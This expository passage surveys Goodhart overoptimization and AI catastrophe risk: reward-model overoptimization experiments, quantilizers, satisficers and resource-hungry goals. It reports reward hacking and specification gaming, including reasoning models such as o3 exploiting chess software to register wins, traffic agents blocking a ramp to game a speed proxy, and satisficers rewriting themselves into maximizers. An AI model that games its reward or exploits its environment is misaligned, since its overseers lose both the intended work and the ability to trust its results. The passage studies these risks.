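The case for a default is weaker than the case for caution. Developers who can't know the distribution of the error can't know that its tail is heavy. The formal results also cover only particular families of distributions, as the paper notes. Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example shows that comparing tails doesn't determine how bad the result will be. In the one direct measurement, Kwa and colleagues found tails that mostly looked thin. The gap between the trained model and its objective could also help humans, because a model that falls short of maximizing a flawed proxy exploits the flaws less.

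The claim is more plausible for agents that earn rewards through their effects on the world. A reward model scores text, and those scores may stay within a narrow range. Profit and many other real-world results have heavy tails, so errors in measuring them could easily have heavy tails too.

### What the base average means for survival

A return to the base average is harmless if the base resembles the present world, as a chatbot's ordinary responses or a company's ordinary decisions do, but lethal if the base consists of arbitrary arrangements of matter, for the same reason that primordial value is so low.

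The same formula can represent survival directly. Let V be 1 in worlds with living humans and 0 in all others, and keep the error independent. Selecting worlds that score above t then multiplies the odds of survival by

P(X > t − 1) / P(X > t).

With standard normal errors, this ratio grows roughly as e^t. Even if only one world in a million contained humans to begin with, their chance of survival would be about even at t = 14 and close to certain at t = 20. With the heavy-tailed errors from the table, the ratio is 1.25 at t = 14 and 1.03 at t = 100, so strong selection leaves the odds of survival almost the same as in the base.

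Thin tails help in this example because the goal gives one point for living humans and the error is no larger in empty worlds. If removing people also freed resources worth two points, empty worlds would score one point higher on average, and with normally distributed errors the odds of survival would shrink roughly as e^(−t). A more accurate proxy would make this worse, because selection would find the empty worlds more reliably.

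The AI's power also affects which base applies. A chatbot that can only write text chooses among passages of text, whatever its reward, while an agent with factories and laboratories chooses among arrangements of matter. A heavy-tailed error that would be a nuisance in the chatbot could therefore be fatal in the agent.

### Measuring the rise and fall

To observe overoptimization in a real language model, researchers need the true value of a great many responses. Asking people is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting another neural network stand in for the people. Their experiment had these steps:

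1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth by definition. They called it the gold reward model.
2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses. They set aside a tenth of the comparisons for checking.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. These were the proxies.
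4. They optimized a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy, and recorded how the gold score changed.

The researchers optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

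Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. On the first curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. On the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Both curves then fall below the starting level. Heavy-tailed errors independent of true value would return the score to its starting level but no lower.

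Best-of-n is a mild form of optimization. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of about 8.5 bits, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 14.4. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to 60,000 and found that the formula still held. Under the formula, sampling does damage slowly. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, returning it to its starting level would take about 5 million samples per response.

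Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. With reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy tolerated more optimization before the gold score began to fall. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better responses and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. In this experiment, the more capable model didn't exploit the proxy any more than the less capable one did at the same distance from its starting point. However, Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and neither model was capable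 enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for systems that are.

They also tested the KL penalty. It made training settle closer to the starting model but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The effect was the same as stopping earlier, though they suspected that other training settings might change this. They cautioned against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to produce the same rise and fall in the gold score.

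Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy may reward length without limit, even where people would prefer a short answer. Under the usual assumptions, random noise in the proxy would slow the rise in the gold score but not stop it. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view by different reasoning. Thin-tailed, independent errors can't make true value fall, and open reward models seem to have thin tails, so they infer that the errors in these experiments depended on true value. They also mention that the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked, may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

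Fresh feedback should help if the cause is extremal. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if developers divided training into k rounds and trained a new proxy before each. If α and β stay the same in every round, and the distances add up, the gain becomes d(α − β log(d/k)). The peak is then k times as high and occurs at k times the distance. They expect this calculation to fail when k is large and each round covers a tiny distance.

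### What later measurements add

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality, as judged by the language model GPT-4, rises and then falls under these methods too. The curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Its typical error was half that of a simple quadratic in KL divergence and about the same as that of a quadratic in d. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a separate reward model, because a set of human choices is also a proxy that a chatbot can fit too closely.

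In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias addressed how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model compared up to 300,000 pairs of responses. They then tested the proxies on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to choose from for each prompt.

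Their theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence in nats (units of about 1.44 bits), M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

There are two separate limits. First, a normal distribution contains few extremely good responses, so finding them means moving far from the starting model. Second, M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and don't distinguish good from bad among the rest. Once K is larger than the logarithm, more optimization can't add anything.

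The safe amount of optimization therefore grows very slowly with feedback. Doubling the number of comparisons supports about one more bit. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support about 18 bits, and 36 bits would take about 90 billion.

In the experiments, the highest gold score achievable with each proxy grew roughly as the square root of log M, as predicted. This curve explained at least 97% of the variation when the gold model's choices were consistent, and about 95% when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain there, but growth was clearly slow in every case.

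These results confirm that a proxy has a limited useful range and that better data extends it. Aouad and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning; they only selected or reweighted responses that the starting model had already written. Their law describes the height of the peak but doesn't predict how steeply true value falls beyond it, which matters more for survival.

### Sudden changes in more capable agents

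Gao and colleagues compared large and small models at the same distance from their starting points, but in practice a more capable agent may also optimize further. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this by giving agents of different capability the same flawed reward. The agents controlled cars in a traffic simulator, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid.

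Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these tasks. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replaced a quantity with a similar one, such as commuting time with average speed, and others measured the right quantity in only part of the area. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, but also the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

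True reward fell as capability rose for five of the nine proxies, and for four of them the fall was sudden. In the clearest case, cars join a highway from a ramp. The agent controls some of the cars, and its proxy is the average speed of all traffic. Small networks learned to merge their cars smoothly, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp so they never merged. Average speed rose because most of the traffic was already on the highway, but average commuting time rose sharply because the people on the ramp never arrived.

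The behavior of the small networks gave little warning of this. In most tasks, proxy and true reward were still positively correlated after training, so checking the correlation wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent of moderate ability. Each detector they report performed close to chance on at least one task.

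The two-world example also had a threshold, but only the weight k changed there. In the traffic task, a small network may have been unable to find or carry out the strategy of blocking the ramp. Greater capability made that strategy available, and it happened to score highest under the flawed reward.

The other four proxies did not cause this harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded survival and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. More capability improved the result because the behavior that best satisfied the proxy also raised the true reward.

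### From scores to survival

None of these experiments measured human survival, and a lower true reward doesn't always mean more danger. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward also counted the cost of treatment. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. In the epidemic task, the proxy left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions before the public could see a reason for them, and it kept the use of intensive care low. Pan and colleagues count both results as failures, which is correct under the true rewards they chose. A simulated person who cared only about staying alive would have preferred the larger network in the insulin task, and perhaps in the epidemic task too.

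The gold scores in the language model experiments are even less related to human survival. A low gold score means that one neural network rated a piece of text poorly. The starting models wrote ordinary prose, and a chatbot that has moved far from it may write rambling or meaningless answers that harm almost nobody. The fitted curves fall without limit, but nobody can use them to calculate a probability of extinction, because no amount of optimization in these experiments could have caused it.

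The experiments support one step in the argument for extinction. They show that a real neural network, trained in the ordinary way, can be a good proxy at one strength of optimization and a bad one at a higher strength, even though the network hasn't changed. This answers the objection that overoptimization occurs only in models built to display it. The argument also requires that the proxy's flaw favor worlds without people and that the AI have the means to create such a world, and measurements of chatbot responses provide no evidence about either.

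The pattern also appears in larger, more recent models and in cases without a learned reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites an experiment in which Bondarenko and colleagues told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess program. When a model inferred that its opponent was too strong to beat legally, it often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. A weaker model with the same instructions could have simply lost because it didn't know how to alter the game.

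Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they measured the gold score at every stage of training. Survival can't be tracked in the same way, because the share of people alive may stay almost constant while an AI becomes more powerful, then fall to zero after a single action. Commuting times jumped similarly once the networks were large enough to block the ramp. Developers would have to watch something that worsens before people start to die, such as how often a system breaks rules to raise its score, and they would have to know that it worsens first.

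## Agents built to optimize less

Designers who can't perfect an AI's goal could build an agent that pursues any goal only moderately. Goldilocks' Law, from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, implies that some mild optimization is useful even with a poor goal, but it doesn't set a limit on the harm the agent can do. The best-known design with such a limit is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer limits how hard the agent searches for a good action, whereas a goal such as making only ten paperclips limits how much the agent is meant to achieve.

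### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a proxy, a fraction q, and a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It then chooses in three steps:

1. Rank all the actions by their expected score on the proxy.
2. Keep the best actions, going down the ranking until their base probabilities add up to q.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

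If q is 1, the agent imitates the base. As q approaches zero, the agent becomes more like a maximizer that can choose any action with a base probability above zero.

A maximizer told to make money on the stock market may choose trades that crash the market, if those earn the most. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 picks from the best 1% of the trades human traders might make, and hardly any of those trades are likely to involve a crash. Taylor presents the design as a formal version of satisficing, which means accepting a good enough action without looking for the best.

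### The limit on harm

A quantilizer divides the base probability of each action it keeps by q and reduces the probability of every other action to zero. (It may keep only part of the action at the cutoff.) If p(a) is the base probability of action a, and P(a) is the chance that the quantilizer takes it, then P(a) is at most p(a)/q. Now let h(a) be the harm that the action does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

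Σ P(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)h(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. This bound holds for every possible harm function h, so the designers don't need to know which actions are harmful.

To apply this to survival, let h be 1 for actions that kill everyone and 0 for all others. If a base action has a one-in-a-billion chance of being lethal, and q is one in a thousand, the agent's chance of choosing a lethal action is at most one in a million. It gets that high only if every lethal action is among the best thousandth. If lethal actions score no better or worse than others, the chance stays at one in a billion.

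No design with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy score than a quantilizer. If an agent took some action a with probability above p(a)/q, and that action happened to be the only harmful one, expected harm would exceed the limit. Each action's probability is therefore capped at p(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score these caps allow by giving the top-scoring actions their maximum probability, working down the ranking until the probabilities sum to 1.

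The cap explains why a quantilizer can be safer than a chatbot with a tight KL penalty. In the heavy-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues' setting, an error above a million had a base chance of 10⁻¹⁸, and a policy could raise that to one in 100,000 with a KL divergence of only 0.0004 bits. A quantilizer with q set to 0.001 has a KL divergence of about 10 bits, over 20,000 times as much, but it can't raise the chance of that error above 10⁻¹⁵.

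The cap also changes which goals humans can survive. In the two-world example, the world without humans had a base probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q at one in a thousand would bring it about at most once in a thousand runs, even if its goal gave that world the highest possible value and the human world none. As long as q stays above two in a million, or about 18.9 bits of optimization, the human world remains more likely under every goal. With the exponential weight at k = 138, which also amounted to 18.9 bits for the original goal, humans could survive a goal only if it valued the empty world less than 0.1 above the human one. If q falls below two in a million, the empty world becomes more likely under any goal that ranks it first, however small the margin.

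### One choice and many choices

A one-in-a-million risk is small for a single decision, but an AI may make very many decisions. In the next table, each decision is assumed to be independent and to carry the full risk that the bound allows.

| Number of decisions | Chance of a lethal action, base distribution | Chance of a lethal action, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
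| 100,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10 million | 1% | 99.995% |

An agent that made one decision a second would make a million decisions in under 12 days. A million copies that each made one decision would run the same total risk as that agent.

The risk is greater when harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose that everyone dies only if the agent takes three particular actions in a row, each with a base probability of one in a thousand. The whole sequence has a base probability of one in a billion. But if each action scores highest at its turn, a quantilizer with q at one in a thousand takes all three with certainty. The multiplier rises from 1/q for a single choice to (1/q)ⁿ for a sequence of n choices.

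Taylor's example of harm from a combination of actions is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. Every trade is ordinary, since the base gives buying and selling equal odds, but together the trades could spell out the code of a hostile AI. Taylor didn't expect a program that quantilized each trade separately to do this, but uses the example to warn against assuming that the harm of a sequence is the sum of the harms of its trades. Under that assumption, a program that did spell out the code would count as only twice as harmful as random trading.

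The remedy is to quantilize over complete plans. The agent ranks whole sequences of actions and picks from the best fraction q of them, so the original bound covers everything it does under the plan. But if q is one in a thousand, the agent then has about 10 bits of optimization for its entire period of operation instead of 10 bits for every decision, so over a million decisions it would behave almost exactly like the base.

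Quantilizing each action separately lowers the odds of any one bad action but doesn't protect human survival over time. Quantilizing a complete plan keeps the risk to human survival within the stated limit, but this covers only the risk from that agent while the plan lasts. The risks add up again if other agents run their own plans or this agent later starts a new one.

### Matching strength to the quality of the goal

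Taylor's bound leaves the choice of q to the designers. In 2023, the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen argued that the agent should work out q from how far it can trust its proxy. He called this approach soft optimization and claimed that it would let developers specify human values less accurately and still get good results.

In Gillen's version, the agent has a probability distribution over how good each plan might be, rather than a single proxy score. It could learn this distribution from demonstrations that people have rated. Its designers also have a limit on how inaccurate the distribution is on average across ordinary plans, which they could estimate by testing the agent's judgments on examples kept out of its training. When the agent moves away from ordinary plans by a factor of up to 1/q, its average inaccuracy can grow by the same factor, for the same reason that harm can. The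 agent considers every set of human values that this larger inaccuracy allows and picks the distribution over plans that does best in the worst case.

Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) contains a simpler version, in which the designers know only that the proxy's average error across the base is small. If the true values are as unfavorable as that error allows, the best strategy is to quantilize, or to do nothing if no q guarantees a positive result.

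An invented case shows how this works. Suppose that proxy scores under the base are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the average error is at most e. The best fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2. In the worst case, all the error is concentrated in that fraction, so the true average could be as low as

1 − q/2 − e/q.

The guarantee is highest when q is √(2e). If e is 0.01, the best q is about 0.14, which guarantees an average true value of about 0.86. Optimizing harder with the same proxy lowers the guarantee, and at q = 0.01 every action the agent might choose could be worthless. If the developers reduced e to 0.0001, the best q would be about 0.014, and the guarantee would rise to about 0.99.

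The formula can also be used to find how bad a proxy can be at each strength. The table does this for a guaranteed average of at least 0.5, which is the average proxy score under the base.

| Fraction q | Bits of optimization | Largest tolerable average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0005 |

The range of tolerable goals widens as optimization weakens, roughly in proportion to q when q is small. It narrows again when q exceeds 0.5, because an agent that barely optimizes can't improve on the base enough to make up for any error. Weaker optimization is also why a capped agent mostly avoids the thin spike that Cross and colleagues constructed. If a spike covers 2.4 millionths of the base, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 chooses from it at most 0.24% of the time.

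These figures measure how good the results are. If extinction has a value of 0, a guaranteed average of 0.86 still allows a 14% chance that everyone dies. The rarity of lethal actions in the base would give humans a much stronger assurance of survival.

Gillen's calculations used small artificial examples with an invented limit on how inaccurate the estimates could be. In some of them, the best policy wasn't exactly a quantilizer, because it also avoided the highest-scoring plans where the estimates were too noisy. He wanted an assistant that could run experiments or solve mathematical problems for alignment researchers without a complete account of human values.

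Later in 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research program, examined whether uncertainty about goals justifies holding back. They concluded that it doesn't when the agent's beliefs about its own proxy are correct, because such an agent already treats suspiciously high scores with caution. In one of the team's examples, the size of the proxy's error varied randomly from action to action, so a very high score mostly indicated a large error. The best choice was an action with a modest score, and an agent with accurate beliefs would find it simply by maximizing expected true value.

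But an agent with inaccurate beliefs is maximizing another proxy, its own estimate of expected value. The team simulated a mixture of safe actions, whose scores were reliable, and unsafe ones, whose scores were mostly noise. An agent that couldn't tell them apart chose badly at high scores. The case for soft optimization therefore depends on errors the agent doesn't know about. Giving the agent beliefs about its own beliefs doesn't solve this, because those can be wrong too. In another example, with several separate sources of error, expected true value fell and recovered repeatedly as the proxy score rose, so stopping early could mean stopping at a low point. The team left experiments with soft optimization to future work.

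### Tests of mild agents

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea in three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately misleading proxy:

- A car had to reach a finish line over a hill, but its proxy rewarded being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward. The maximizer leaned until it fell over.
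- A pinball player had to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but its proxy was the score alone. The maximizer trapped the ball.

The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. They beat the maximizer on true reward in all three tasks. Compared with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, they did clearly better only in the hopping task with q at 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines, but the paper's results fully support this only for the maximizer.

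Taylor's guarantee applied only to the pinball task, yet the quantilizers did better at hopping. Carey points out that a trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one, because it learns from a limited number of demonstrations and copies them imperfectly. These were small networks playing simple games, so the results are weak evidence about a system that could endanger humanity.

Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used on chatbots, has a similar guarantee. A response must be among the n samples to win, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its base probability. This limits harm but doesn't prevent overoptimization, and their gold scores still rose and then fell. Aouad and colleagues found that more human feedback supports stronger selection, which is consistent with Gillen's idea of matching strength to knowledge. Neither they nor Gao's group tested an agent that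 sets its own limit.

Finding one action in the best fraction q takes about 1/q samples, so a small q requires many samples. Training a network to act like a quantilizer directly is even harder, because developers can't measure the unknown harms that the guarantee is supposed to limit. A reply in the comments on a newsletter from the research organization Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the design as "more of a theoretical tool" than something people could build.

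### Where a safe base would come from

The bound is useful only if the base is safe, and a safe base may not exist. If the base were random arrangements of matter, the bound would be worthless, since nearly all of them are lethal. Gillen proposes using a model of human behavior instead, since people rarely do anything that could kill everyone. But a learned model of people makes strange errors, and these are part of the base too. If one output in a million is a fatal error, a quantilizer with q set to one in a thousand could produce such an error in up to one of every thousand choices.

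Nobody could confirm a figure of one in a billion by testing, because 95% confidence would require watching about 3 billion independent actions, with no lethal ones, in conditions like those the AI will face. Human behavior is also safe partly because most people have little power. The same careless command could do far more damage coming from an agent that ran laboratories and weapons, so the base becomes more dangerous as the agent's power grows.

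Another difficulty is that the bound counts harms but not benefits. Taylor noted that ordinary actions may have enormous, unforeseeable effects, some very good and others very bad. Under the base distribution, these would cancel out. A quantilizer could keep or even multiply the harmful effects while losing the benefits that had offset them. Carey proved that quantilization has the best guarantee when the proxy can overrate actions but not underrate them beyond some fixed amount. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit, plain imitation or maximization has a better guarantee, depending on the case.

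A safe base may also be too conservative to be useful. The surgeons' records contained neither the laser nor the acid, so a quantilizer based on them would use neither. Designers could broaden the base to include unfamiliar methods, but if useful inventions are as rare in it as lethal ones, any q small enough for the quantilizer to find a useful invention will also allow it to choose a lethal one.

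### Maximizers, rivals and drift

A satisficer may build a maximizer because that is the easiest way to get a good enough result. MIRI, announcing Taylor's paper, replied that building a maximizer needn't be a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer will seldom hand over to a maximizer if its base distribution makes doing so very unlikely. With a base probability of one in a million and q set to one in a thousand, it would do so in at most one in a thousand choices. This argument is weaker for an AI that imitates AI researchers, whose ordinary work includes building stronger optimizers. Gillen accepts that a quantilizer might build or become a maximizer, and his best suggestion is to penalize plans that gain much more power than designers expect a quantilizer to have.

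Limited agents may also lose to unlimited ones. A company could always get a little more from its system by reducing q, and each reduction would seem harmless until one caused harm. Gillen agrees that this is tempting, though he thinks a q derived from evidence would be slightly harder to tamper with than one picked by hand. He proposes soft optimization as a temporary measure, in which a limited system helps researchers find a more lasting solution for more powerful AIs. This would protect people only if the limited system were good enough at research to finish before someone else deployed an unlimited one. Taylor left open what abilities a cautious agent would need to stop a rogue AI project.

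Goal drift is less dangerous in a quantilizer than in a maximizer if only the proxy drifts. The bound doesn't depend on the proxy, so even if the goal drifted from curing diseases to killing people, the probability of a lethal action would still be at most 1/q times the base rate. But drift could also change q or the base. In a neural network, the goal and the restraint may not be separate parts, so training that alters one could alter the other. Even if q never changes, developers could undo the restraint by training each new system to imitate the last one, which would make the old quantilizer's behavior the new base. If q is one in a thousand, a lethal action that had a one-in-a-billion chance under the original base could become certain by the third generation.

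## Goals that want ever more resources and goals that can be satisfied

Even an agent that isn't a quantilizer could be less dangerous if its goal is easy to satisfy. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more metal, while one whose goal is to make a fixed number may have no use for more once it has made them. The two goals differ in resource appetite, the degree to which extra matter, energy or space still advances a goal once the agent has plenty. A goal is satiable if resources beyond some amount advance it little or not at all.

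### An illustration with 100 resources

An invented model shows how appetite, power and direction interact. The world contains 100 kinds of resource, with 10 units of each. Humans die if there are fewer than 2 units of one kind, food. An AI can convert any resource into any other, unit for unit. It converts a share s of everything, from 0 to 1, into the mix it prefers and leaves the rest alone, so s represents optimization strength.

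The AI's goal gives every resource a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The value of x units of a resource with weight w depends on the type of goal:

- **Linear (wx):** ten times the resources are worth ten times as much.
- **Square-root (w√x):** ten times the resources are worth about 3.2 times as much.
- **Logarithmic (w log x):** multiplying the resources by ten adds 2.3 to the total value, however much the AI already had.
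- **Reciprocal (−w/x):** value rises towards a ceiling of zero, so a well-supplied AI has almost nothing left to gain. This goal is satiable.

Suppose that every set of weights adding up to 1 is equally likely. The share of goals that spare the humans then follows in a few steps:

1. Even if the AI wants no food at all, 10(1 − s) units remain. That is at least 2 units as long as s is no more than 0.8, so up to that point every goal spares the humans.
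2. At s = 1, the amount of food is whatever the AI prefers. A logarithmic goal is best served by giving each resource a quantity proportional to its weight. Food gets 1,000w units, so the humans live if its weight is at least 0.002.
3. With 100 weights, the chance that a particular one is at least t is (1 − t)^99. For t = 0.002, this is about 82%.
4. Under a square-root goal, quantities are proportional to the squares of the weights. The squares add up to about 0.0198 on average, so food needs a weight of about √(0.002 × 0.0198), or 0.0063. The chance of that is about 54%.
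5. Under a linear goal, the AI converts everything into the resource with the highest weight, which is food one time in 100.
6. Under a reciprocal goal, quantities are proportional to the square roots of the weights. Even a resource with a very low weight gets a fair amount, and about 97% of goals spare the humans.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a world with 100 units of each resource, where humans still need only 2 units of food.

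| Type of goal | s = 0.8 or less | s = 0.9 | s = 1 | s = 1, ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | 100% | 99% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Logarithmic | 100% | 90% | 82% | 98% |
| Square-root | 100% | 63% | 54% | 82% |
| Linear | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

### What the model implies for goal drift

As long as s is at most 0.8, the direction in which the AI's goal drifts doesn't affect human survival. Even if the AI went from valuing only food to placing no value on it, everybody would still eat. Above 0.8, survival depends heavily on how much the goal rewards acquiring more resources. Raising s from 0.80 to 0.81 cuts the share of linear goals that humans survive from 100% to 1%, but the share of logarithmic goals falls only to 99%.

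How much drift humans can survive depends on whether the AI's goal gives less value to each extra unit of a resource. Under a logarithmic goal, which does, the weight on food can fall to a fifth of the average weight of 0.01 before anyone dies, even at s = 1. Under a linear goal, food has to keep the highest weight of all 100 resources, and even a tiny change that moves it into second place is fatal.

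Direction still matters in one respect: whether the goal values food at all. Suppose a goal gives weight to only five resources chosen at random. The chance that food is one of them is 5%, so at s = 1 no more than 5% of such goals can spare the humans. The shares that do are about 5.0% for logarithmic goals, 4.5% for square-root goals and 1% for linear ones. Extra resources can't raise the 5% limit, because an AI that gives food no weight converts all of it however rich the world is.

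A goal with a fixed target can escape this limit. Suppose an AI's goal ignores humans and requires only 100 units of each of five resources. The AI already has 10 units of each, so it needs another 450. If it takes them evenly from the other 95 resources, it uses 47% of each, and the humans keep 5.3 units of food and survive. The AI could want up to 810 units in total without killing anyone by taking them this way. In the world with ten times the resources, it starts with 100 units of everything and has no reason to convert anything.

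Two things that people often call power therefore have different effects in the model. An AI is more dangerous when it controls a larger share of the world, but a richer world makes it less dangerous if its goal can be satisfied or if it places diminishing value on additional amounts of what humans need.

### Weaknesses of the model

Uniform weights favor human survival because they give nearly every resource some value. Real goals might concentrate on a few things. If the weights are drawn from a more uneven distribution (a Dirichlet with parameter 0.1 instead of 1), about ten resources typically get most of the weight, and the share of logarithmic goals that humans survive at s = 1 falls from 82% to 29%. But developers train AIs on human text and human approval, which could give food a much higher weight than a random draw would.

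The results also depend on how someone divides the world into resources. If they replace food with ten separate foods, any one of which could keep people alive, humans survive linear goals 9% of the time instead of 1%, even though the world and the AI are the same.

Humans also need many things at once. If they needed 2 units each of ten different resources, they would survive only about 14% of logarithmic goals at s = 1, and no linear goals. With ten times the resources, the logarithmic share would rise to 82%. The threshold of 0.8 would not change, because an AI that leaves a fifth of everything also leaves a fifth of each resource humans need.

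In the model, using one resource never damages another. In reality, waste heat from an AI's factories could ruin farmland that the AI never intended to use. An AI may also use up a resource it values. Valuing farmland protects people if the AI wants crops, but not if it wants flat ground for solar panels. The percentages are therefore useless as forecasts. The comparison between linear goals and goals that can be satisfied is more robust, because an AI with a linear goal puts everything into the use it values most, whatever the weights are.

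### The AI that wants only ten paperclips

In the model, an AI with a fixed target always knows when it has reached the target, and then it stops. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that a real agent would stop. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, gives his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still gain by becoming more certain that there are ten. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for some goal, at humanity's expense.

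Suppose an agent's goal has a value of 1 if ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. The agent has counted them and puts the chance of a mistake at one in a million. If each further check halves that chance, the next check adds 0.0000005 to the expected value and the tenth adds about 0.000000001. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent that maximizes expected value and has no other use for its resources never stops checking.

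The small size of these gains matters when an agent's strength is limited. In the two-world example, a gap of 0.1 in goal value put the even point at about k = 138. In the paperclip example, turning the planet into equipment for counting paperclips can add at most 0.000001. If that world also started out a million times less likely, the even point would be at about k = 13.8 million. So a fixed target can make a goal survivable across a much wider range of strengths, even though it doesn't make the goal safe at unlimited strength.

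Small gains are also easy to outweigh. Suppose seizing the planet carries a one-in-a-billion risk that people fight back and destroy the paperclips. After ten checks, the agent's remaining doubt is slightly smaller than that risk, so the agent would risk more than it could gain by seizing the planet. This protection, too, weakens as the AI becomes more powerful.

Whether the goal has an end time also matters. If the agent wants ten paperclips to exist at noon tomorrow, nothing it does after noon can affect whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep checking. It may still seize whatever would improve its chances before noon. Wanting ten paperclips to exist forever is much worse, because the agent always has a reason to guard them against anyone who might melt them down.

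### Agents that settle for enough

The ten-paperclip agent keeps checking because it maximizes, even though its goal has a ceiling. A satisficer would stop once its expected result was good enough. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined this idea in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer values every additional paperclip equally but has a target of 9. When it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected number is 9, so it has met its target and doesn't count them again.

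Armstrong argued that a satisficing agent could still be as dangerous as a maximizer. If an agent maximizes some quantity, the expected amount of that quantity is at least as high as if the same agent only satisfices, unless others punish it for maximizing. An easy way for an agent that can rewrite its own code to reach its target is therefore to turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer work out the details.

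A reader supplied a case where a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or hold out for 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her target, which makes her expected total 8.5. If she were a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10, and her expected total would be 9. She can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

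Another reader replied that an agent able to choose a whole strategy in advance would commit to refusing the 9 without needing to rewrite anything. Armstrong saw this as a further reason for concern, because such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in these cases.

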